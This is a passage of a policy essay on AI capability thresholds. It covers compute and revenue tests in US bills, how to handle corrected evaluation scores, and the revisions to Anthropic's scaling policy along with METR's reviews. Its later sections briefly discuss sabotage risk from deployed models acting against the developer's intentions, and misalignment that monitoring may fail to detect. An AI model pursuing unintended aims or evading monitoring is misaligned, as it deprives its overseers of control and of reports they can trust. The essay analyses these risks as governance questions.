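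The developer can still use the other definitions on the list for a sensitivity check, by publishing the decision that each would have produced. In the seven-row table above, for example, raw and effective compute lead to opposite decisions, and the most direct evidence, the laboratory trial, is missing. If every definition led to the same decision, there would be little reason to argue about which is best.

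Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, proposes using two sets of weights to check scores that combine ten mental abilities into one measure of general intelligence. Some researchers weight each ability at 10 percent. Reynolds would give more weight to abilities that seem more central in humans, such as reasoning, and report both totals with a range for the uncertain weights. In the paper's invented example, a model scores 69.5 with equal weights and 71.3 with Reynolds's illustrative weights. If the threshold were 70, the model would cross it only with Reynolds's weights, and a single published total would not show that the result depended on the weighting.

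A developer can weaken a sensitivity check by listing only lenient definitions, all of which place the model below the threshold. It can also rewrite a definition later, as Anthropic did with its AI research threshold. Outsiders therefore need a chance to propose definitions while the list is still a draft.

### Compute and company size in American law

Two versions of SB 1047 show how coverage depends on whether a model must meet one test or both. In May 2024 the bill covered a model if it took more than 10^26 operations to train, or if it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The second test would have caught efficient models that needed less compute, but the bill risked covering too many models as training methods improved. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the performance test with a cost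 test. A model then had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost, which risked covering too few models.

California's SB 53 uses compute alone to decide which companies owe its lighter duties. Any company past the 10^26 threshold must publish a short report with each new model and report serious incidents. The heavier duties, such as writing and following a safety framework, apply only if the company also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators raised that figure from $100 million to meet objections to the bill. In the law's findings, in AGORA's copy, they acknowledged that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, which may require more legislation.

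The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts the same compute and revenue tests and drops its earlier test of training cost. In both states, the revenue figure can be badly out of date. A company whose revenue grew from $300 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 would not face the heavier duties until January 2028, even if it released a dangerous model before then.

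A revenue threshold can also miss a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on federal legislation, criticises an earlier draft bill for this and points to Safe Superintelligence, a start-up reportedly worth $32 billion. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, would close part of the gap because its basic duties depend on compute alone. A "large" developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months, and the government would recalculate both figures monthly. A laboratory with no revenue would therefore still escape the heavier duties, however much it spent. Requiring only one of the two would fix this, but it would also cover any company past the compute threshold with more than $50 million in revenue, so the revenue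 threshold would have to rise.

### Regulating developers instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes deciding what to regulate mainly by the characteristics of the company. Its sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

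They argue that model thresholds already miss important cases. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used too little compute for SB 1047 to cover it. Other risks do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from spies, or combine a capable agent with a weaker model that contains dangerous knowledge of biology. Regulating the company also avoids most arguments about whether an update is a new model, such as the one over Google's Deep Think. The company could report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities in any of its systems.

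If finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one. This is a serious problem for a trigger that treats missing results as negative. It is less serious if the trigger treats them as positive, because the company then has to test to avoid the safeguards.

Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators have long treated connected companies as one, and SB 53 already counts affiliates together. The other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that a rule for the biggest spenders will not cover dangerous abilities if they spread to cheap models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier.

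Company size is a good test of who should have to run evaluations, because it does not depend on the results. But a large developer has many harmless models, and its budget does not show which of its models need safeguards. The developer still needs capability thresholds to decide that.

### Precise tests and broad descriptions

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year. The department must consider whether companies can tell before training that a definition covers them, whether this is simple to work out, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute, revenue and spending do fairly well on these criteria, while descriptions of ability, such as "significantly help", do badly on all three. However, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that some ways of counting compute would let developers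 leave out substantial parts of their work.

A precise threshold is of little use if it is unrelated to the danger. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared company frameworks and found that xAI required its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The institute found that xAI had not tied either limit to a threat scenario or to particular safeguards. The first limit measures whether the model refuses, not what it knows, and a model could meet the second while lying 49 percent of the time. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds described real dangers, but the institute found no clear link between most of those descriptions and particular tests.

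Meta's framework partly joins the two. It starts with a catastrophic outcome, such as attacks that exploit unknown flaws in popular software. It then describes a scenario in which a model finds flaws that would take an expert team a month or more, at much lower cost, and lists the abilities the model would need. The framework is less definite about how to test for those abilities, because Meta has no fixed set of evaluations and chooses them according to the model's abilities and the latest research. This helps Meta replace saturated tests, but also lets it choose a test after seeing early results.

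*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) argues for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin for error. One way to build such a threshold is to have a precise cutoff trigger the safeguards by itself and use a broader description to add models that the cutoff misses. A developer could overturn a positive result only with a stronger test named beforehand, not by appealing to the description. Developers would lose some certainty, since a model below the cutoff might still need safeguards, but whoever decides which models to add could limit this by publishing the evidence for each addition.

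## What to do when a result is corrected after the decision

Even when a developer defines its threshold carefully, someone may find a mistake in the score after the decision. In the laboratory-planning example, the developer released a model that had scored 46 against a threshold of 50, and biologists later corrected the score to 53. A developer should write a rule for such corrections before it knows whether they will raise or lower the score.

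A correction can raise or lower the score, and the first result may or may not have triggered the safeguards.

| Correction | Safeguards already triggered | Safeguards not triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Upward | The safeguards stay, and the developer checks whether the model has also passed the next threshold | If the new score is past the threshold, the developer has missed a crossing and must apply the safeguards now |
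| Downward | If the new score is below the threshold, the first result may have been a false alarm, and the developer can consider lifting the safeguards | The decision stands |

A correction changes the decision only if it moves the result across the cutoff. Under the confidence-bound rule, for example, the developer would already have applied the safeguards at 46 passes, so the biologists' correction would not have changed that decision. The correction would still matter for later models, because the developer may use the same faulty grader on them.

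### What a developer can still undo

After a false alarm, a developer can remove its filters in days, but it cannot recover the lost sales or give users back the time they lost to blocked requests.

If a corrected result shows that a released model had crossed a threshold, the developer's options depend on how it released the model. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can add filters, limit the riskiest functions to vetted users, or withdraw the model. It can also search its records for people who used the dangerous ability, though it cannot take back the answers they received. If the developer published the weights, it can stop distributing them, but anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep using it and can remove its refusals.

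This difference between hosted and published models should affect the original decision. Suppose a model past the threshold does harm at a steady rate, the correction arrives after four weeks, and people would otherwise use the model for two years. If the developer hosts the model and can then apply fully effective safeguards, the public faces four weeks of harm, compared with 104 weeks, or 26 times as much, if the developer published the weights. If the loss ratio for the hosted model is 100, the ratio for the published one is 2,600. In the 100-task example with even prior odds, the highest score that counts as below the threshold falls from 38 passes to 30. Real safeguards are less than fully effective, so the difference is smaller in practice, but a developer should still demand much stronger evidence before a release that it cannot reverse.

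### The first value or the revised one

Central banks have long had to act on figures that statisticians later revise. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a simple rule for the interest rate that the US Federal Reserve controls:

interest rate = 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap

All three are percentages. The output gap is the amount by which the economy's output is above or below its estimated potential.

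In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (1997, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2001), Orphanides calculated what this rule would have advised in each quarter from 1987 to 1992, first with the Federal Reserve staff's estimates from the time and then with data from late 1994. The difference between the two sets of advice had a standard deviation of 0.58 percentage points and reached almost 2 points in one quarter. The quarterly change in the actual interest rate had a standard deviation of only 0.54 points, so the revisions to the advice were about as large as the rate changes the rule was meant to guide.

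A short wait would not have solved the problem. Orphanides compared the original advice for each quarter with the advice from data available a year later, and found that the differences had a standard deviation of 0.67 points and a maximum of 1.7. The staff also tended to underestimate output relative to potential, putting it an average of 1.25 percent below, while the later data put it only 0.23 percent below. With a weight of 0.5 on the output gap, that alone lowered the rule's advice by about half a point.

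Revised data can also mislead people about why a past decision was made. In the revised data, the interest rate in 1992 was below the level that the rule advised, and some observers suggested that the Federal Reserve was helping the economy through financial difficulties. On the data available in 1992, the rate was above the rule's advice. The recovery looked much weaker at the time, and the official announcement that the recession had ended in March 1991 came only in December 1992. A later paper, *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2001), also used the data available at the time to dispute the view that weak responses to expected inflation had caused the instability of the 1970s.

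A trigger for AI safeguards should use the first value to determine whether the developer followed its rule, and the revised value to determine what the developer must do from the day of the correction. The developer in the example complied on Monday and had to apply the safeguards once the biologists had finished. If only the first value counted, a model known to be past the threshold would stay on sale without safeguards. Applying the revised value to the past as well would mean that the developer had broken a rule it could not have followed. European law does backdate obligations to the day a model met the compute threshold, but this is fairer than backdating a revised evaluation result because a provider can count its compute in advance.

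A developer could then benefit from a careless first test, so the first value should protect the developer only if the test met published standards, such as a minimum elicitation effort and a grader that staff had checked against human experts. Developers should also keep every version of a result, because a rule that works well on corrected scores may fail on the scores available when the decision was made.

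A record of past corrections also helps the developer set its margin. The 100-task test has an uncertainty of about 5 points from chance alone. If corrections have typically moved scores by 7 points, and the two errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(5² + 7²), or 8.6 points. A margin of twice that is about 17 points, so the model may pass at most 32 tasks instead of 40.

AI thresholds differ from monetary policy in two ways. First, a central bank can move its rate by a quarter of a point and adjust it again a few weeks later, so a small error in the data leads to a small mistake. At a threshold, correcting an evaluation score by a few points can decide whether the safeguards apply. Second, official statisticians revise their figures on a schedule, while an AI developer often grades its own test and decides whether to look for mistakes.

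Developers could schedule revisions in advance, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does. The Bureau, which produces US employment and price figures, publishes estimates before all the businesses in its samples have reported, because users want them early. It then revises them at regular, planned times as the remaining reports arrive. A developer could commit to having experts regrade a random sample of answers a month after every determination. Corrections would then be routine, and staff would need less courage to report them.

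### Minimum periods before a trigger switches off

If a score stays close to a threshold, safeguards could switch on and off with every new test. The United States has faced a similar problem with extended unemployment benefits, which give people extra weeks of payments when unemployment in their state is high.

Under the standard trigger described in the Department of Labor's *Federal-State Unemployment Compensation Program* (2016), benefits begin when the share of insured workers claiming unemployment payments averages at least 5 percent over 13 weeks and is at least 120 percent of its average for the same weeks of the previous two years. States may add a trigger based on a survey, which requires an unemployment rate of at least 6.5 percent over three months and at least 110 percent of the rate in the same months of either of the previous two years.

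Under *Extended Benefit Periods* in the Code of Federal Regulations, extended unemployment benefits start in the third week after a state meets a trigger. They must then stay on for at least 13 weeks and, once they stop, stay off for at least 13 weeks. In late November 2020, Minnesota's 13-week insured unemployment rate fell to 4.80 percent. The Department of Labor announced that the benefits would end on 19 December, which meant they could not restart before late March, even if unemployment rose again.

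Under the programme, a state may correct a week's claims figures for three weeks after that week. If it finds a mistake later, it uses the correct number from then on, but its earlier decisions to start or stop benefits stand. For the survey-based trigger, the Department of Labor uses the first published rate and never reopens the decision, even if the rate is revised. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of “on” and “off” indicators*, an older version of the regulation, explains that it is impractical to recover money already paid or to judge claims for past weeks in which people had not made the required job search. Anyone may challenge a figure under state law, but the challenge does not delay the change in benefits.

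Details of the calculation can matter even with such firm rules. Until 2011, the Department of Labor dropped the extra decimals when comparing a state's unemployment rate with earlier years. If the rate rose from 6.2 to 6.8 percent, the new rate was 109.7 percent of the old one, which the Department cut to 109, short of the required 110. The Department then switched to rounding, which turns the same figure into 110 and triggers the benefits. An AI developer should settle such details before it has a result, because afterwards everyone will know which method clears the model.

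The programme's history also suggests that states are slower to adopt a sensitive trigger when they must pay part of the cost. From 1991 to 1994, during a downturn, benefits were on in only 111 of 2,226 state-months, partly because the claims-based trigger missed many states in trouble. Congress added the more sensitive survey-based trigger in 1992, but only 11 states had adopted it by the start of 2009, and benefits were on in just 38 of 2,438 state-months from 2001 to 2004. The federal government then began paying the full cost instead of the usual half, and the number of states with the survey-based trigger rose to 38 within the year. From 2007 to 2011, benefits were on in 1,055 of 2,392 state-months. The Department attributes this increase mainly to the new adoptions, though a severe recession accounts for some of it. AI developers who pay for their own safeguards have a similar reason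 to choose an insensitive trigger.

A minimum period for each status reduces switching. Suppose a developer tests a model every month on 100 fresh tasks, uses the simple comparison with a 50 percent threshold, and the model's true score is exactly 50 percent. Its status will change five or six times in the first year. If each status must last at least three months, it can change at most three times. But the evidence is no better, because a single noisy score still decides the status when the three months are over.

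Unemployment does fall, but a finished AI model rarely loses an ability, so a lower score usually means that the test has changed or that the result varied by chance. For a dangerous model, a compulsory period with safeguards is reasonable, but one without them would be reckless. Thirteen weeks brings 13 new claims figures but may not bring any new capability evaluations, so for AI it makes more sense to set the minimum as a number of new tests than as a number of weeks.

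### Waiting for confirmed data

The World Bank tried a much stricter approach with its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, meant to help the poorest countries respond to large outbreaks. In 2017 it bought up to $425 million of insurance, $320 million of it through bonds. Investors received interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met every condition in the contract.

The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus. At least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak. There had to be at least 250 cases, at least 250 deaths in the developing countries the contract counted, and at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries. Confirmed cases had to exceed 20 percent of the total, and cases had to be growing exponentially.

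| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 March | The 12-week condition was met |
| 31 March | The growth condition was first met |
| 13 April | The two-week period for calculating growth ended |
| 16 April | The independent calculation agent reported that growth had met the condition |
| 27 April | The facility allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries |
| 30 September | All the money had reached its recipients |

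The first date comes from Artemis, a news site about catastrophe insurance, which notes that the pandemic had by then far exceeded the requirements for cases and deaths. When the last condition was met, the world's poorest countries had reported 4,653 cases. By 24 April they had reported 35,195, more than seven times as many, and the facility had not yet allocated any money, according to the World Bank's *PEF Allocates US$195 Million to More than 60 Low-Income Countries* (2020).

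The pandemic insurance paid out $195.8 million, which was the maximum for a coronavirus and more than the $107.2 million that donors had paid in premiums. The Wall Street Journal's *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020) reports that $132.5 million came from the bondholders and $63.3 million from the rest of the programme. The money arrived too late to help contain the early spread.

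It might also have failed to pay at all. In *The future of pandemic financing*, an analysis from the Centre for Disaster Protection, Meenan argues that a slightly different path of reported cases could have left the growth condition unmet. Early case counts are volatile, and the 12-week window may have been meant to let them settle. Meenan suggests that the growth condition also lowered the premiums by making payouts less likely. He counts seven conditions. If a severe outbreak had an independent 95 percent chance of meeting each one in time, it would have only about a 70 percent chance of meeting all seven.

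The Devex opinion article *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* favours simpler insurance that pays out more often, even though it would cost more and sometimes pay out unnecessarily. The facility's separate cash fund was already closer to this, and had paid $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in 2018 and 2019. A committee decided when to use the fund, and the money moved within days of approval. An AI developer can combine the two approaches by applying provisional safeguards on early evidence and keeping the demanding tests for the final determination.

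AI developers have less reason to wait than the bondholders did. The bond payments were grants, so nobody could recover the money after a false alarm, and investors wanted conditions that could not be disputed. A developer can remove a filter if later tests show that it was unnecessary. Waiting is also more dangerous for AI because confirmation may never come unless someone pays for another test, whereas new case reports arrive during an outbreak regardless of what the insurer does.

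### Safeguards that rise quickly and fall slowly

These cases support an asymmetric rule, often called a ratchet. The developer applies safeguards after a worrying first result and lifts them only after confirmed evidence that the model is below the threshold. Missing a real crossing usually does more harm than a false alarm, so weaker evidence should be enough to apply safeguards but not to lift them.

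Confirmation is needed because repeated testing gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold, and the developer runs a fresh 100-task test each month under the confidence-bound rule. If one clear result is enough to lift the safeguards, the developer has a 42 percent chance of lifting them within a year. Requiring two clear results in a row reduces that chance to about 2 percent.

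If a developer must get two clear results in a row before removing safeguards, harmless models near the threshold will keep them for a long time. A model with a true score of 40 percent would need about four tests on average, but one with a true score of 45 percent would need about 21. The developer would do better to run one test with 1,000 fresh tasks, which would usually clear the 45 percent model.

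A larger test would not remove a systematic error. Before lifting safeguards, the developer should therefore be able to explain why the first result was too high, for example by identifying answers that the grader wrongly accepted. Without an explanation, a lower score may only mean that the second team was worse at elicitation. The new test should use different graders and include a positive control.

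Critics object that a ratchet discourages testing, because a developer may prefer not to test if one bad score brings months of safeguards that are slow to lift. The strength of this objection depends on the default for untested models, as it does with rules that regulate whole companies. Suppose a test costs 1, the safeguards cost 10, and the developer thinks the test has a 30 percent chance of triggering them. If untested models stay free of safeguards, testing has an expected cost of 1 + 0.3 × 10, or 4, while not testing costs nothing. If untested models get the safeguards by default, testing still has an expected cost of 4 but not testing costs 10, so the developer has a good reason to test.

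That reply works only if the developer has a realistic chance of clearing its model. At these costs, testing is not worthwhile if that chance is below 10 percent. A very strict ratchet can therefore remove the incentive to test that the default was meant to create. The rule should state in advance which test would lift the safeguards and give reviewers a deadline for responding to the result.

A developer may still avoid optional tests early in training, when no default yet applies. One solution is to make safeguards easier to lift if they began after an optional early test. They could end as soon as the model passed the planned full test, without a second confirmation.

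### What developers must do today

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections against known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic may change the details, but the measures must remain at least as robust over time. The policy lists no test result that would let Anthropic lift them.

A company can weaken a promise to keep a level of protection by changing what that level requires. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. That may be right, but such a promise means less if the company can reduce the requirements just before the level takes effect.

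Anthropic handles new evidence mainly through its risk reports, which it must publish every three to six months. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For some internal models, the deadline is 30 days after it determines that their risks significantly exceed those it has analysed. Each report must review internal deployments since the last one and discuss whether the decisions to deploy still look reasonable given new information. This is useful because it separates what staff knew at the time from what they learned later.

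The policy has no separate deadline for publishing a corrected test score. Anthropic generally reports changes to its safeguards in the next risk report, so outsiders might not learn of a change for up to six months. That is too long if the change means a model already in use has crossed a threshold.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires the companies that sign it to assess risk throughout a model's life. They run quick evaluations at trigger points they choose, such as a date, an amount of compute or a new group of users. They must also monitor the model after release and consider serious incidents. If any of this evidence is worrying, they must widen their assessment or do a full one. Every model needs a full assessment before it goes on the market. In later rounds, companies may reuse earlier findings that are still appropriate, which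 should rule out a test result they now know to be wrong.

Signatories to the Code must review their safety framework at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate. The Code's examples of such reasons include safeguards that have become less effective and models whose capabilities have materially changed. The review must list any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them. Signatories must record what changed in every update and why, and give the European Union's AI Office the full text within five business days.

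Deadlines are tighter for serious incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must report one within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve it, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A wrong test score is not an incident of this kind, since it may have harmed nobody. But if the correction puts a released model past a threshold, regulators need to know just as quickly, and a 2-day limit would be reasonable.

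Most corrections are less urgent and could go into a public log. The Bureau of Labor Statistics keeps one that covers even trivial mistakes. In July 2026 it removed incorrect energy prices for the Tampa area, named the affected data series and gave a date for publishing the correct figures. It also reissued another release to fix a table's title. An AI developer's log should also list which decisions relied on the old score and whether the new one changes them, including any decision to clear another model by comparison.

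Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments in safety frameworks had weakened over time without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat without a record of changes. The same problem arises when a developer replaces a score without saying so.

### Ratings that change after release

Anthropic raised a risk rating after release in August 2026 because of a gap in its classifiers. A rule for corrections therefore has to cover evidence about safeguards as well as test scores. Anthropic could still close the gap because it hosts the models, but all it could do about eleven months of past conversations was search them for misuse.

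Lowering a classification is harder for a developer, because it means giving up protection based on new evidence. Under European law, a provider can formally contest its model's systemic-risk classification.

OpenAI has left open a similar step for GPT-6 Astra, whose biology label is still provisional, but it has not said what result would justify it. It could publish the required result in advance and promise to keep the safeguards until a second team had confirmed the finding. If laboratory studies then cleared Astra, OpenAI could lift the server-side restrictions, and restore them if the new result also turned out to be wrong.

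## Who applies the threshold and who may change it

If OpenAI ever removes the biology label from GPT-6 Astra, it will have chosen the test, judged the result and written the rule it applied. Most developers have the same control, and they can also change the rule. They pay for the safeguards when a model crosses a threshold, but if they fail to detect a crossing, much of the harm would fall on other people.

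This can affect even an honest developer's decisions. Suppose a missed crossing causes society 100 times as much loss as a false alarm. The developer bears all of the loss from a false alarm but only a twentieth of the loss from a missed crossing, through lawsuits and lost customers, so its own loss ratio is 5. On the 100-task test with even prior odds, it would clear a model with up to 38 passes if it counted everyone's losses, and up to 45 if it counted only its own.

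A developer that wants to avoid finding that its model has crossed a threshold can delay the test, because many duties begin only once there is a result. It can also interpret an ambiguous result in its own favor or change the threshold. Each of these may have a good reason, such as a better test or a clearer definition, so outsiders often cannot tell why the developer did it.

Anthropic gave this incentive as one of its reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026. As Williams and Freund point out, a company that avoids declaring that a threshold has been crossed could give a misleading picture of the risk.

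Companies sometimes act against this incentive. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them, and OpenAI declared Astra to be at its Critical level for cyberattacks. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a reply to a critic in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives another example. Anthropic had models of its Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks the company probably lost a large part of a lead of several months by waiting. But outsiders know about these decisions because the companies announced them. Companies don't announce crossings they never looked for, so these examples cannot show how often companies follow the incentive.

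### Who decides now

At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the policy, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, added a requirement that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, both approve a risk report if the decision to go ahead relies partly on the model adding little to the risk from other companies' models. Once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, which is easier than checking whether its conclusions were right.

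Version 3.0 required an independent review of a report's reasoning only if the model met the very high bar of being "highly capable" and Anthropic judged that it had significantly redacted the report. Anthropic has since changed the governance and review of these reports, according to its *Risk Report* (August 2026).

Other developers' arrangements are no more independent. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group. Google's framework used to name three councils that oversaw its decisions, but now refers only to the "appropriate governance function".

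In the European Union, the European Commission can overrule the developer and put a model in the systemic-risk class even if its training compute is below the threshold. The Commission considers criteria listed in an annex to the AI Act, including the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. A scientific panel of independent experts, selected by the Commission, can prompt a decision by sending a formal warning called a qualified alert, but the panel cannot classify a model itself. The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider starting six months after the decision. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it.

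American developers still decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of which is law. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

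Developers are trying to influence these laws too. A leaked draft bill from Anthropic would override significant parts of state law. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, objected that the bill would also make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model.

### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy, more than any other developer, so its revisions are the best place to see how such a policy changes.

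| Version | Date | Main changes to thresholds and duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises a pause if models outrun the company's safety procedures |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Allows interim measures when the required safeguards are not ready |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Removes sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
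| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the implied pause, redefines the AI research threshold, introduces risk reports |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | 2026 | Further revisions; by August, Anthropic had updated its thresholds for AI research and novel weapons |

Anthropic began to weaken the pause commitment long before 2026. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' frameworks. In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". It also let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to pause training if a model required stronger security than the company had. Zhu found no mention of the change to the general promise in Anthropic's account of the revision.

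The early versions of Anthropic's policy also had an escape clause in a footnote. At first it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

Anthropic loosened the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, shortly before first applying it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had by then also dropped its 2023 commitment to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy included capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the current policy lacked the detailed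 warning-sign evaluations that the original had promised. A document marking every edit discussed the change, but the main version history did not explicitly mention it.

In October 2025 Anthropic tried a different kind of accountability by publishing a risk assessment together with an internal review and a review by METR. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger that the company's deployed models would act against its intentions. Anthropic produced it as practice for future duties under the policy.

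Version 3.0 required such reports regularly. It also separated the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Protection against theft by governments, for example, became a recommendation. The company began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it reports on but does not treat as binding.

Earlier that month, Anthropic had relied on its staff survey to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. Version 3.0 dropped that AI research threshold and replaced it with the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model reached the old threshold, but it promised only to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap if a model reached the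 new one.

There were good reasons to replace the old threshold, which METR also criticised. But Anthropic dropped the threshold within weeks of a disputed decision that its model had not crossed it, and at the same time reduced the duty attached to it.

### The argument over version 3.0

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. The main argument for it was that if Anthropic alone stopped and fell behind, it would lose its ability to do safety research. He did not expect governments to solve this problem soon by regulating every developer. A single company might also be unable to put some of the safeguards in place. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND's judgement that security against the most capable attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining its higher safety levels so that they would be easy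 to meet, but concluded that this would undermine the point of the policy.

Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. In their view, Anthropic could have kept its pause commitment and obeyed it, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. Obeying it would have meant falling behind. Using the escape clause would have encouraged the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund therefore preferred dropping the commitment openly, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

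They still worried that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without adding risk reports, and that Anthropic would largely be judging its own work. They also thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. They argued that if the main problem is that nobody can safely slow down alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

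Critics thought the damage to trust was more serious. Mowshowitz first argued that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. In a follow-up post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he assesses the new version on its own terms and reads it as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time. He also cites Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic does not follow its own recommendations for the industry, at least while it is ahead, its experiment in self-governance has largely failed. Calvin later criticised Anthropic's separate legal compliance framework for having no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility.

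Williams and Freund are right that a commitment has little value if the company would not keep it, but Anthropic can also rewrite its promise to publish risk reports. Version 3.0 attaches fewer duties to crossing a threshold, which makes it easier for Anthropic to admit a crossing and should make it more candid. Reducing those duties is worthwhile only if the reports are candid enough for other people to act on them.

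### What METR could check

METR's reviews are themselves the best evidence of their candor. METR had already found that the February report's section on automated research gave inadequate evidence. In May, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly.

In October, METR published a review of the August report's section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes. The reviewers agreed with the new rating as their best guess, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They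 put less weight on Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check its claims against the underlying records. Examples found only in the internal version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

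METR had much more access for its next review, published on 5 November. It spent about 11 weeks interviewing staff and studying internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

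METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

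METR's estimate alone cannot establish whether Anthropic's threshold was crossed. The threshold of doubled progress lies well inside METR's interval. The February version of the policy also compared progress with 2018 to 2024, while METR's comparison period ran up to October 2025, and Anthropic had updated the threshold by August. But if the estimate is roughly right, Anthropic would struggle to rule out that the threshold had been crossed under the February wording.

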